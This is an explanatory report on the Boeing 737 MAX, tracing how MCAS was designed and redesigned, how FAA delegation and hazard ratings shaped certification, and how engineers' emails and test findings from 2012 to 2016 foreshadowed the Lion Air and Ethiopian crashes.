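# Internal safety warnings at Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes

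## The 737 MAX, MCAS and how the aircraft was certified

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle airliner that entered passenger service in May 2017. On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX flying as Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, Ethiopia, killing all 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor near the nose sent false readings to flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did not clear it to fly again until November 2020.

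Pilots who flew the MAX before the first crash had no description of MCAS in their manuals. But Boeing employees had been raising doubts about the software and the aircraft for years, in emails, test records and complaints to managers. Those doubts concerned a few technical points and a certification system in which Boeing's own employees did much of the regulator's work.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

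In 2011 Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft to compete, so it decided to put new engines on the existing 737. The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Its judgments are blunt, but its evidence comes largely from Boeing's and the FAA's records and from interviews with the people who ran the program.

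The 737 sits low because Boeing designed it in the 1960s, when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage into the hold by hand. On the 737 Next Generation (NG), the MAX's predecessor, the engines cleared the ground by 17 inches, compared with 29 on Boeing's 757. The MAX's larger engines would not fit in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher.

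The move changed how the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack (AOA), the angle between the oncoming air and the wing. When the nose was already high, engine thrust tended to push it higher. If the angle grows too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls, and the pilots must usually push the nose down to recover.

For certification, test pilots must fly a wind-up turn, a tightening turn at high speed and a high angle of attack. FAA rules require the force on the control column to change smoothly throughout, but on the MAX, pilots pulling back on the column felt the resistance slacken. Boeing's engineers first considered vortex generators, small metal vanes on the wings. These did not solve the problem, so the engineers turned to software.

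Boeing has denied that MCAS was an anti-stall system. Dennis Muilenburg, its chief executive at the time of the crashes, described it as a way to give the aircraft the handling pilots prefer. That fits the software's original purpose of improving handling in wind-up turns, and may help explain why so many people at Boeing thought of MCAS as a minor refinement.

### One activation, step by step

The tail of a 737 has a small horizontal wing called the stabilizer. An electric motor tilts it to keep the aircraft balanced, or "in trim", so that the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. The column moves the elevators, which are hinged panels on the stabilizer's rear edge. The stabilizer is more powerful than the elevators, so if it tilts far enough in the nose-down direction, the nose will drop even if the pilot pulls back hard on the column.

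MCAS worked through the stabilizer, and only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. An activation went as follows:

1. A vane on the side of the nose, the AOA sensor, measured the angle of the oncoming air and sent the reading to the flight control computer.
2. If the reading was above a set threshold, MCAS tilted the stabilizer and the nose went down.
3. The pilot, feeling the nose drop, pressed the trim switches on the control wheel, which tilted the stabilizer back the other way.
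4. If the sensor still showed a high angle after the pilot released the switches, MCAS activated again.

With a working sensor this cycle ends quickly, because lowering the nose reduces the angle, but a broken sensor's reading stays high whatever the aircraft does. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times. If the pilot trims back less than MCAS adds each time, the nose-down trim builds up into a severe "mistrim", a stabilizer position in which the pilot has to keep pulling against a heavy load.

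Pilots could stop MCAS with the cutout switches on the console between them, which disconnect the stabilizer motor, and then trim by hand. They learn this as the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, one that keeps moving without a command. Boeing assumed that pilots would interpret an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabilizer and deal with it within four seconds.

That assumption was weak because a false AOA reading also produced wrong airspeed and altitude displays and set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. An ordinary runaway does not come with so many other warnings. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that Boeing had never evaluated how all these alerts together would affect a crew. The board also compared the two flights that crashed with an earlier Lion Air flight on which MCAS had misfired but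 the plane landed safely. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure recounts that the pilots responded differently each time, and never in the way Boeing had assumed.

Every MAX had two AOA sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating sides between flights. The sensors are vanes that stick out into the airflow, where birds and jetways can hit them. The committee cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases of damage on US aircraft since the early 1990s. A single bent or badly calibrated vane could therefore start the cycle. A Boeing engineer had asked about this weakness by email in December 2015. Boeing had also intended the cockpit to show an alert when the two sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft.

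Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with more safeguards for the KC-46 Pegasus, a refueling tanker that it derived from its 767 airliner for the US Air Force. The tanker uses MCAS because its balance shifts as it moves and unloads fuel. Its version takes readings from at least two AOA sensors and can move the stabilizer only once per activation, with limited power. A pilot can switch it off by pulling back on the column, which did not stop MCAS on the MAX. Boeing therefore knew of the safeguards that the MAX lacked, though the comparison does not show why its engineers left them off the airliner.

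### The March 2016 redesign

MCAS on the MAX was originally designed to activate only at higher speeds, and only when both the angle of attack and the G-force (the load that a hard maneuver puts on the aircraft) were above set limits. An airline crew would rarely, if ever, have met those conditions. This first version could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.

The MAX first flew in January 2016, and test pilots soon found that it handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds as well. On 30 March 2016, Boeing's engineers presented a fix to the program's leaders in Everett, Washington. MAX general manager Keith Leverkuhn and chief project engineer Michael Teal approved it. MCAS would now activate at lower speeds too, and its maximum stabilizer movement rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Slower air exerts less force on a control surface, so the stabilizer had to move further to have the same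 effect.

The redesign made each MCAS activation up to four times as large. It also removed a safeguard, perhaps without anyone recognizing it as one. The original software activated only when G-force and angle of attack were both high. The new version worked at ordinary G-forces, so one false angle-of-attack reading was enough to trigger it. This could now happen in the first minutes after takeoff, when the crew is busy and the aircraft is still low.

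Accounts differ on whether Boeing properly told the FAA. The company told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had informed the FAA and foreign regulators of the wider operating range "on numerous occasions", and that FAA staff had watched the new version operate in certification flights. The slides for the March meeting included a plan for communicating with the FAA, with simulator sessions in June and test flights in July. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes, found that the certification plans and some of the safety documents were never updated to describe the change. The FAA officials in Seattle who decided how much training pilots would need did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash.

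These accounts are compatible. The committee itself accepts that Boeing did not hide the existence of MCAS from regulators. But details reached separate groups within the FAA piecemeal, and some of the people who most needed them did not receive them.

### Delegation and the authorized representatives

The FAA must approve a new airliner's design, by issuing a type certificate, before the manufacturer can sell it in the United States. For the MAX, Boeing applied to amend the certificate that the 737 had held since 1967. Reviewers of an amendment concentrate on what has changed and the areas the change affects, which saves a lot of repeated work on parts with a long service record. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that reviewers working this way can miss how a seemingly small change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew.

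The FAA delegates most of the checking involved in certification. US law allows this, and the agency has delegated certification work for more than 50 years. Since 2005 it has done so mainly through the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorizes a company to carry out certification tasks through a unit of its own employees. In the MAX years these employees were called authorized representatives (ARs). Boeing had about 1,500 of them, while the FAA office that oversaw the company had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers.

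When an AR examines a test result and finds that a component meets the rules, the AR is acting for the FAA, but Boeing pays the AR's salary and supervises the AR's work. The arrangement is defensible because a manufacturer's engineers know their product better than any outsider can, and aviation authorities elsewhere delegate too. But it also creates a clear risk that ARs will favor Boeing. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, the FAA had to specify that the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA "will not advocate" for the company.

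The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several cases in which ARs, who act on the FAA's behalf, raised a safety concern with colleagues at Boeing but did not pass it on to the FAA, because no rule required them to. Boeing's internal procedures also restricted direct contact between ARs and the FAA office, so a concern could circulate inside the company for months and never reach the agency.

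In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, reported that weaknesses in certification and delegation had hindered oversight of the MAX. According to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021), the auditors concluded that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its members were independent enough.

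The FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification to Boeing as the program went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification plans. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

The FAA handled the MCAS documents the same way. They fell mainly under two certification plans, one for the stabilizer and elevators and one for the automatic flight controls, and the FAA initially kept approval of the main safety analysis under each plan. In December 2016 it accepted Boeing's latest analysis of the stabilizer and delegated the approval to Boeing's ODA. In January 2017 it rejected a revised analysis of the automatic flight controls because some information needed correcting, but also delegated approval of the corrected version. The FAA certified the MAX on 8 March 2017. During the program, FAA staff and Boeing had produced 88 "issue papers" on particular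 features of the aircraft, none specifically about MCAS.

AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the auditors found the FAA and Boeing had followed established processes, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The House committee was harsher, concluding that the regulatory system is at fault if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in less than five months.

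### Hazard classes and the single-failure rule

Much of the argument over MCAS comes down to how Boeing classified its failure. For each way in which a system can fail, engineers assess the consequences and assign one of four classes:

- **Minor:** the failure slightly reduces safety margins or adds a little to the crew's work.
- **Major:** it reduces safety margins significantly or makes the crew's work distinctly harder.
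- **Hazardous:** it reduces safety margins by a large amount, or causes serious or fatal injury to a small number of those on board.
- **Catastrophic:** it can be expected to kill many of those on board, normally with the loss of the aircraft.

A failure's severity class determines how rare the failure must be and how much redundancy, such as a second sensor, the design needs. For large transport aircraft, FAA guidance requires a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", meaning less than once in a billion flight hours.

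No single component's failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The House committee quotes this rule from the FAA's circular for small aircraft, but the same principle applies to airliners.

Boeing's engineers rated an unwanted MCAS activation during a wind-up turn as hazardous, below the top class of catastrophic, because they assumed trained pilots would recognize it and use the cutout switches. Boeing did not consider a second sensor necessary under that rating. If the rating had been catastrophic, reliance on one vane would have conflicted with the single-failure rule.

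The hazard rating therefore depended on the pilots as much as on the software. The failure was survivable and the single sensor acceptable if pilots reacted in about four seconds, but not if they took much longer. An employee who doubted that crews would react in time was in effect questioning both the hazard rating and the single-sensor design.

### Training levels and the promise to Southwest

When a manufacturer modifies an aircraft, the FAA decides how much "differences training" pilots of the older model need before they fly the new one. There are five levels, from A to E. At Level A, pilots read highlighted pages of a manual or a bulletin and take no test. Level B is for differences with only minor effects on procedures. It consists of lectures, videos or computer lessons, followed by a test, which can be a self-test on the computer. Requirements rise through Levels C and D to Level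 E, which calls for training in a full flight simulator or in the aircraft itself. Boeing wanted the MAX to require no more than Level B, because pilots would then need no simulator training.

Teal told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that Level B training "was a design objective" for Boeing, and the target was 16 hours or less. In July 2014, before the FAA had made any such decision, Boeing announced in a press release that NG pilots would not need a simulator course. In May 2015 the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group in Seattle, which set the training requirements, disagreed with Boeing in an internal memorandum and listed six new systems that might require more than Level B. The list did not include MCAS, which was then still in its weaker form. The FAA eventually accepted that Boeing had resolved its concerns, and in August 2016 it provisionally set the requirement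 at Level B. It estimated that pilots could finish the approved computer course in about two hours.

That decision had large commercial value. Simulator training costs airlines money and takes pilots off the schedule, and MAX simulators were scarce. As late as January 2020, there were only 34 full-motion MAX simulators in the world. American Airlines had one for its 4,200 737 pilots.

Boeing also had money at stake in the outcome. Under a contract of December 2011, it agreed to pay Southwest Airlines, the first US customer for the MAX, $1 million for each MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. It would also reimburse Southwest for direct training costs if the FAA required simulator sessions or more than ten hours of training. The committee puts Boeing's exposure at nearly $400 million, but that figure appears to include 115 aircraft on which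 Southwest held only options. The 34 in its fleet and the 246 on firm order would bring the total to $280 million. Even on the lower count, a new feature that pushed the MAX above Level B could have cost Boeing hundreds of millions of dollars.

Leverkuhn and Teal both said that they had been largely unaware of the Southwest contract, and both defended the Level B goal on grounds of safety. Leverkuhn argued that a pilot may fly an NG on one leg of a trip and a MAX on the next, and should not have to keep remembering which one it is. That is a sound reason to make the two aircraft handle alike, but a much weaker one for giving pilots no training on a system that only the MAX has. Leverkuhn also acknowledged that if Boeing had missed the goal, a shortage of simulators would have delayed the MAX's entry into service, and the "larger impact" would have been compensating the airlines.

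## Engineers' emails on sensor failure and repeated activation, 2015 to 2016

In an email thread in December 2015 and several more in June 2016, Boeing engineers discussed both parts of the failure that later brought down two aircraft: a faulty sensor and software that kept undoing the pilot's trim. Most of the messages are short and technical, and several of the answers in them were wrong.

### The question of 17 December 2015

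The first thread began with a problem in simulation rather than with sensors. The House Transportation Committee (2019) printed a copy in the record of its hearing on 30 October 2019, with the subject line "MCAS Stab Rapid Reversal on PSIM model". "Stab" is the stabilizer, and PSIM was a computer simulation. Names and many of the figures are missing from this copy, but the argument is still clear. One engineer was running simulations in which the angle of attack swung rapidly up and down. MCAS kept reversing the stabilizer, which did not return exactly to its starting position, and the errors added up over many swings.

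On 11 December a colleague asked how large the simulated input was, and whether the engineer was "declaring we have a problem now". The engineer replied on 14 December that the input was large because the aim was to trigger MCAS from level flight, and that the simulation ran with the software's G-force condition switched off. If gusts of that size continued, the engineer wrote, the stabilizer would run away, and the pilot would have to correct it with the trim switches or engage the autopilot. But the engineer was not "declaring we have issues", as long as Boeing accepted that case for the first flight.

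In a reply on 15 December, the colleague disliked the result but found it hard to see as realistic, and asked for a run in which gusts or the control column moved the aircraft, rather than one that fed angles directly into the software. When the engineer ran it with the column, MCAS was hard to trigger, and the stabilizer returned to its original position within the required limits.

The last message in the hearing copy dates from 17 December. Its writer, apparently the skeptical colleague, began with how long a pilot could keep up repeated control movements. The writer then asked, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures with the MCAS implementation", or did the system do some checking? The next sentence returned to the oscillations, which the writer did not see "as a concern with what I know now".

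*The Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), the House Transportation Committee's transcript of the same hearing, lists the writer in its contents as an employee of the Aero-Stability and Control group. DeFazio and Larsen, the Democrats who chaired the committee and its aviation subcommittee, told colleagues in a letter that the writer worked in the division that designed MCAS. The committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) says the writer was also an AR. The person who asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor therefore helped design the aircraft and had authority to certify some of it for the FAA. The published copies of the email do not give the recipients' names or jobs.

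MCAS was vulnerable because it relied on one angle-of-attack sensor and did not check the reading against any other source. The consequences would have been smaller in December 2015, because the original design also required high G-forces, so a false angle alone would not have activated MCAS in ordinary flight. The engineer running the simulation therefore had to switch off the G-force condition. The redesign three months later let MCAS activate at ordinary G-forces, so in that respect the simulation was closer to the aircraft that airlines eventually flew than to the design it was supposed to test.

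The hearing copy of the email thread ends with the message containing the question. The final report quotes no reply, but it lists the question among those that colleagues "ultimately dismissed". A later release, the House Transportation Committee's *Boeing Records (Second Set)*, includes another copy of the thread, labeled "Faulty AOA Signal MCAS Shuts Down Email". The label is the committee's, not Boeing's, but it suggests that someone assured the engineer that MCAS would shut down if the signal was faulty. An engineer gave the same assurance in writing six months later.

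### The test flight of 13 June 2016

By June 2016 Boeing was testing the redesigned MCAS. On 13 June a test pilot flying a low-speed maneuver found that MCAS countered his attempts to trim the aircraft. The House Transportation Committee used Boeing's internal emails to trace what happened next.

The engineer who had asked about the single sensor in December looked at a plot of the flight data and wrote that the "ratchiness" of MCAS was making the aircraft oscillate. The word fits what the pilot had experienced, because the software kept moving the stabilizer back in one direction, like a ratchet. The engineer recommended looking into it through a squawk, an entry in Boeing's system for tracking flight-test problems until someone resolved them. One of the test pilots filed the squawk.

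The aircraft on this flight was flying slowly with its nose high, so its angle of attack was above the threshold for MCAS. Nothing in the published messages suggests that a sensor had failed. The pilot trimmed the nose up, the angle stayed high, and MCAS trimmed the nose down again. A broken sensor later produced the same cycle on the Lion Air flight, but a pilot with working sensors could end it by lowering the nose or flying faster.

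### The answers of 15 and 20 June

Two days after the flight, an engineer asked several colleagues in the same thread, "What happens when we have faulty AOA or Mach number?" The Mach number is the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, and MCAS used it and the angle of attack to determine how far to move the stabilizer. Another engineer replied that "if they are faulty then MCAS shuts down immediately". The committee identifies both only as Boeing engineers.

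On both accident flights the sensor was faulty and MCAS did not shut down. The engineer may have been thinking of failures that the flight control computer could detect, such as a lost signal. A bent or badly calibrated vane still sends a signal that looks normal but has the wrong value, and a computer that reads only one sensor has nothing to check that value against. Before the Lion Air crash, for example, mechanics fitted a faulty replacement sensor without recalibrating it, according to Alabama Public Radio's *3 Takeaways From 2 Days Of Tense Boeing Congressional Hearings* (2019).

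Boeing later contradicted the engineer's answer of 15 June, which covered only the harmless case in which erroneous inputs disable MCAS. In a presentation to the FAA after the Lion Air crash, the company explained that erroneous inputs could either disable MCAS or make it activate when it should not. The House Transportation Committee printed the presentation with the hearing.

A second exchange began on 16 June, when another engineer emailed colleagues with questions about the trim problem in the squawk. A colleague replied on 20 June that they thought the concern was about meeting technical certification requirements. "I don't think it is safety," the colleague wrote, except that the pilot "could fight the MCAS input" and eventually end up "in a large mistrim".

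That exception is the most accurate forecast in any of these emails. According to Boeing's presentation, MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full activation of 2.5 degrees took about nine seconds. If the pilot reacted after four seconds, the stabilizer would already have moved about 1.1 degrees, nearly twice the original design's limit. If the pilot then trimmed back one degree less than MCAS had added each time, the stabilizer would be three degrees out of place after three cycles, further than any single activation could have moved it. MCAS was supposed to undo its own movement once the measured angle of attack fell half a degree below the activation point, but this could not happen if the sensor was stuck on a high reading.

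Boeing's reasons for expecting a mistrim to stay small came from older aircraft. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) explains that the size of a mistrim depends on how fast the stabilizer moves and how soon someone stops it. Since the 707, Boeing had assumed that a pilot would normally stop a runaway while the elevators still had plenty of power to control the aircraft, and the assumption had held for 60 years. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the stabilizer from moving nose-down. Boeing had to disable this cutout for MCAS because the software was meant to work in maneuvers where the pilot is already pulling back. In Satcom Guru's view, Boeing then no longer had a basis for assuming that a mistrim would stay small. The engineer who wrote on 20 June seems to have understood that a mistrim could grow, but still did not class it as a safety matter.

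### The review meeting of 22 June

Boeing held an "MCAS Review" meeting on 22 June to settle the issue. It had planned for its own pilots and the FAA's to fly the redesigned software together around 11 July. The House Transportation Committee reproduces part of the minutes, which were emailed on the day of the meeting.

The group first discussed the squawk, which was that MCAS did not let the pilot trim at 13 percent above the stalling speed and "would take out whatever trim was input". The solution was to raise the angle of attack at which MCAS activated, so that it would not interfere when crews trimmed at that speed. The minutes describe this as an "easy fix" with "no real requirement violation", though the change would reduce the workload when Boeing demonstrated the aircraft for certification.

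The group then considered a sensor that failed at a high reading and activated MCAS. It concluded that other systems would also react to the failure, such as the stick shaker or the automatic trim for high speeds, that "MCAS is small in comparison", and that there was "no need to redesign". At the bottom of the email, the writer wrote that all the changes were minimal, so there would be "no additional flight testing".

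The discussion of a failed sensor is hard to reconcile with the 15 June answer that MCAS shut down whenever its data were faulty. If that answer were right, a failed sensor could not have made MCAS move the stabilizer. Within a week, the group had either corrected the answer or ignored it. Recognizing that a bad sensor could trigger MCAS did not change the outcome, because the group now relied on MCAS having a small effect.

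Raising the threshold probably solved the problem the test pilot had reported. At that speed the true angle of attack would now fall below the activation point, so MCAS would not change his trim. The change offered very little protection against a sensor that read far too high, because the false reading would also exceed the new threshold.

It is less clear that no requirements were violated. Boeing's design criteria required that MCAS not "have any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane", as DeFazio and Larsen note, and that it not interfere with recovery from a dive. The committee cites the coordination sheet of 30 March 2016 for these requirements, so they predate the meeting. Removing whatever trim a pilot puts in looks like an objectionable interaction. The group could reasonably answer that this had happened only in an unusual slow maneuver, and that the fix would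 prevent it. However, MCAS violated both criteria on the accident flights.

Some evidence supported the claim that MCAS was "small in comparison." In written answers printed by the House Transportation Committee, Boeing described a simulator test from early 2016 in which MCAS activated without cause and moved the stabilizer three degrees nose down, which was then the system's limit at low speed. Boeing's pilots rated the effect as minor, the lowest of the four hazard classes. The test gave the group grounds to think that a crew could handle one large activation at low speed, but it did not show what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly.

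The group correctly expected other systems to react, but it was wrong to treat their alerts as a reason to worry less about MCAS. In practice, the alerts made MCAS harder to recognize. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the combination of alerts did not prompt the pilots in the accidents to start the runaway stabilizer procedure at once when MCAS first moved the stabilizer.

The decision on flight testing applied only to the changes the group had just agreed, and flight tests of MCAS continued. Boeing told the committee in written answers that certification flights began in August 2016 and that crews flew conditions involving MCAS until January 2017, at times with FAA pilots at the controls. In low-speed stalls, the software moved the stabilizer nearly to its 2.5-degree limit. These flights could show that MCAS worked when the aircraft was actually close to a stall. In the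 tests of control malfunctions, the MCAS failure Boeing lists is a loss of the function, meaning that MCAS does not work when it should. A crew could pass all of these tests without seeing what MCAS would do after a false sensor reading.

### Boeing's defence of the review

Boeing defended the meeting in a written account of how it had designed and certified MCAS. The House Transportation Committee's *Boeing Records (First Set)* lists this account as a response to the committee's letter of 1 April 2019. According to Boeing, the technical discussions had covered the possibility that a faulty AOA sensor would activate MCAS repeatedly. A group of technical experts and pilots had evaluated this possibility and decided, "based on their collective expertise", that no redesign was needed. Crews would be able to manage the condition with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures".

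If this is accurate, the people in the discussion considered the scenario that later caused the crashes, a bad sensor together with repeated activation, but misjudged it. That makes the outcome more troubling in one respect, because Boeing cannot then argue that nobody had thought of the combination.

The quoted minutes support only part of Boeing's later account. They show that the group discussed a failed sensor and also discussed MCAS undoing a pilot's trim, but they do not mention a failed sensor causing repeated activation. They also give a different reason for leaving the design alone. According to the minutes, the effect of MCAS was small compared with the other effects of the failure, whereas Boeing later said that crews would be able to cope. Short notes leave a lot out, and the group may have discussed both reasons. But Boeing has no fuller record from the time. It told the FAA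 in December 2018 that engineers and test pilots had judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single activation, and that the reasoning was in the email of 22 June and not in the formal certification documents.

Repeated activations are "no worse than a single one" only if the pilot fully restores the trim after each, so that the next starts from the same position. Boeing's hazard assessments assumed roughly this. According to the same presentation, they assumed that pilots would readily notice the trim wheel turning, the flight path changing or the column growing heavy, and would immediately trim away the extra force. They also assumed that if the nose-down trim continued, pilots would treat it as a runaway and follow the memorized procedure.

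Boeing had not tested those assumptions against a realistic failure. In the simulator, it fed single activations directly into the trim system, without simulating the failures that might lead to an activation or their combined effects in the cockpit. A pilot in such a test would have felt the stabilizer move without the stick shaker or false displays. The test pilots also knew they were assessing the stabilizer, whereas airline crews had no description of MCAS in their manuals. By 2016, Boeing already had a simulator result in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to react to a runaway and found the condition catastrophic.

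Boeing's better argument is that it followed assumptions common across the industry. FAA guidance was based on the same four-second response to a runaway stabilizer. But the House Transportation Committee reports that the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the FAA's guidance on how fast pilots recognize and respond to a failure. The panel noted that pilots in real accidents may take much longer. Wide use of the assumption spreads responsibility beyond the people at the meeting, but it does not make the assumption safe for a failure that looked so unlike an ordinary runaway.

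Boeing has since conceded much of this. DeFazio asked the company what it had learned from the crashes about a faulty AOA sensor that it had not known before. Boeing answered that the assumptions about how pilots would react "proved not to be accurate in these accidents", and that the risk from a false reading was greater than it had thought. It did not say that the fault itself was new to it.

### Warnings or routine questions

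The committee calls the December question "remarkably prophetic" and the concern about repeated activation "incredibly prescient". DeFazio showed the December question on screens at the hearing, according to Aerospace America's *Boeing chief plans to stay as lawmakers press for more accountability*. Shown alone, it looks like a warning that Boeing dismissed. John Hamilton, the chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, saw it as evidence of engineers asking questions "in an open culture", Alabama Public Radio reported.

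Hindsight is a problem in judging these emails. DeFazio told the hearing that Boeing had handed over hundreds of thousands of pages, and investigators who already knew how the aircraft had crashed were bound to pick out the messages that seemed to predict it. Engineers on a large aircraft program ask many questions about what happens if a part fails, and most presumably get correct answers and never appear in a congressional report.

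The December email was a question rather than a warning. An engineer who gives a warning normally says what could go wrong and wants someone to act on it, but the writer described no accident, asked for no change, and raised the sensor in passing during a discussion of something else. The case for calling it a warning would be stronger if the writer had rejected a poor answer or taken the matter to someone with the power to change the design. The published messages do not show the writer pressing the point or taking it to the FAA.

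But certification depended on a correct answer to this routine question, whether or not the person asking was worried. Boeing had to know what a single failure would do before it could apply the FAA's rule against single failures that cause a catastrophe. AOA sensors also fail often enough for the risk to be practical. The House Transportation Committee cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment.

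The squawk is closer to a warning. A pilot had seen the software work against him, an engineer asked for an investigation, and a formal entry ensured a response. Boeing fixed the problem in the form the pilot had encountered. The danger lay in a broader version of the problem, in which the software acted on a false reading instead of a true one, and the squawk process did not require anyone to investigate that.

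The messages of 15 and 20 June are harder to classify because the most important content is in the replies. One engineer asked about faulty data to check how the system worked, and a colleague gave a wrong answer with complete confidence. The engineer who foresaw a large mistrim was explaining why the squawk was not about safety. Neither engineer was giving a warning, but the two subjects together covered most of the accident sequence: a false reading sets off MCAS, the pilot fights it, and the stabilizer ends up far out of trim.

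Boeing could have checked the answers in 2016, so they can't be excused as mistakes that only hindsight revealed. Engineers could have simulated a stuck angle-of-attack reading, with all the alarms it would trigger, and watched whether MCAS shut down. They could also have let MCAS activate several times against a pilot who didn't trim back enough.

Boeing's redesign of MCAS after the crashes addressed the same points. Muilenburg told the House Transportation Committee that MCAS would compare both sensors before activating and would activate only once. Boeing had already given the KC-46 tanker similar safeguards. He said MCAS would also never move the stabilizer further than a pilot could counteract with the control column alone.

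## Test findings and fault reports in Boeing's formal records

The engineers' questions of 2015 and 2016 mostly stayed in email, but Boeing recorded two other findings in documents that it numbered, revised and kept on file. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to stop a runaway stabilizer and judged the result catastrophic. In 2017, Boeing discovered that a cockpit alert about the angle-of-attack sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing's authorized representatives (ARs) knew of both findings. There is no record that anyone told the FAA or the airlines about either before the Lion Air crash.

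### The simulator trial of 2012

On 1 November 2012, more than three years before the MAX first flew, an engineer in the program's Aerodynamic Stability and Control group sent two Boeing test pilots an email titled "MCAS Hazard Assessment". The engineer summarized recent simulator sessions in which the stabilizer ran away during a wind-up turn, the maneuver Boeing had designed MCAS for. The pilots had to notice the movement and stop it with the cutout switches. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published extracts from the email.

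One pilot, helped by what the engineer called "teamwork", recognized the problem and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch, with less teamwork in trimming the nose back up, and "found this catastrophic". Boeing's engineers later recorded that this was because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from going too fast.

The engineer then asked whether pilots with training in the system, or knowledge of it, would respond quickly enough to justify a rating of hazardous, or whether Boeing should "step up to catastrophic" on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the pilot who had reacted faster replied that the question needed more analysis.

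Boeing may have done some follow-up testing. Its later documents cite summaries of simulator sessions on 31 October and 6 November 2012, so at least one session took place after the email. The final rating was hazardous.

This email is closer to a warning than another engineer's December 2015 question about single sensors. The engineer who sent the email reported a test result, identified the decision that depended on it, and wrote to people who could help decide. The engineer did not press for the higher rating but set out the case for it.

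### What each rating would have required

The engineers put the result in the coordination sheet, the internal document that set out the requirements for MCAS and the assessment of its failures. The House Transportation Committee printed two versions of it with its October 2019 hearing. At the stabilizer speed given in both, 0.27 degrees per second, the test pilots' findings for a wind-up turn line up as follows:

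| How long the stabilizer runs | Distance moved | Test pilots' finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 seconds (the original limit of MCAS) | 0.65 degrees | Major |
| 3 seconds | 0.81 degrees | Hazardous |
| About 4 seconds | About 1.1 degrees | Hazardous |
| More than 10 seconds | More than 2.7 degrees | Catastrophic |

The sheet's summary table is slightly stricter and rates the first case hazardous too. Either way, the same fault was rated more severe when the pilot took longer to stop it.

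The choice between the top two classes mattered a great deal for the sensors. Suppose, for illustration, that one angle-of-attack vane gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flight hours. If the result is catastrophic, a design with one vane breaks the single-failure rule, and the failure is 10,000 times more frequent than the limit of one in a billion flight hours. With two vanes and software that compares them, both would have to fail in the same way at once. If the failures are independent, that happens in about one flight hour in ten billion.

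A hazardous failure does not have to be as rare as a catastrophic one, and no rule forbids a single component from causing it. Boeing could also factor in how rare the maneuver was. It distinguished a "normal flight envelope", which covered routine flying, from a wider "operational" envelope that included wind-up turns. Using a figure from FAA guidance, it assumed an aircraft is outside the normal envelope one-thousandth of the time. In the illustration, a false reading would then coincide with an extreme maneuver only once in 100 million hours.

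Boeing rated unintended activation as major in the normal flight envelope and hazardous in the operational envelope, which is why Aviation Week gives the rating as "major" while other accounts give it as hazardous. Boeing explained to the FAA in December 2018, in slides that the House Transportation Committee printed, that if a failure was rare enough for a major rating in normal flight, the factor of a thousand would also make it rare enough for a hazardous rating outside it. In practice, the sensor therefore only had to meet the standard for a major failure.

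Because the MCAS hazards were rated major, Boeing did not evaluate them in its system safety analysis, and it told the FAA that this followed the agency's rules. In a separate study of single and multiple failures across the whole aircraft, Boeing's engineers listed a false reading from one AOA sensor, which was enough to trigger MCAS, but decided on their own judgment not to analyze it. They did analyze the loss of one sensor followed by a false reading from the other, and found it potentially catastrophic until the crew recognized the problem, because the main displays would be misleading. They accepted that risk because crews were trained for it and because two such failures together were extremely improbable.

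Boeing's engineers had a reasonable basis for discounting the trial at the time, when MCAS still had its original design. They had let the stabilizer run until the pilot stopped it. A false activation of the original MCAS would have stopped by itself after 0.65 degrees, or about two and a half seconds, whatever the pilot did. On that view, the pilot who reacted slowly had faced a worse fault than MCAS could cause in one activation.

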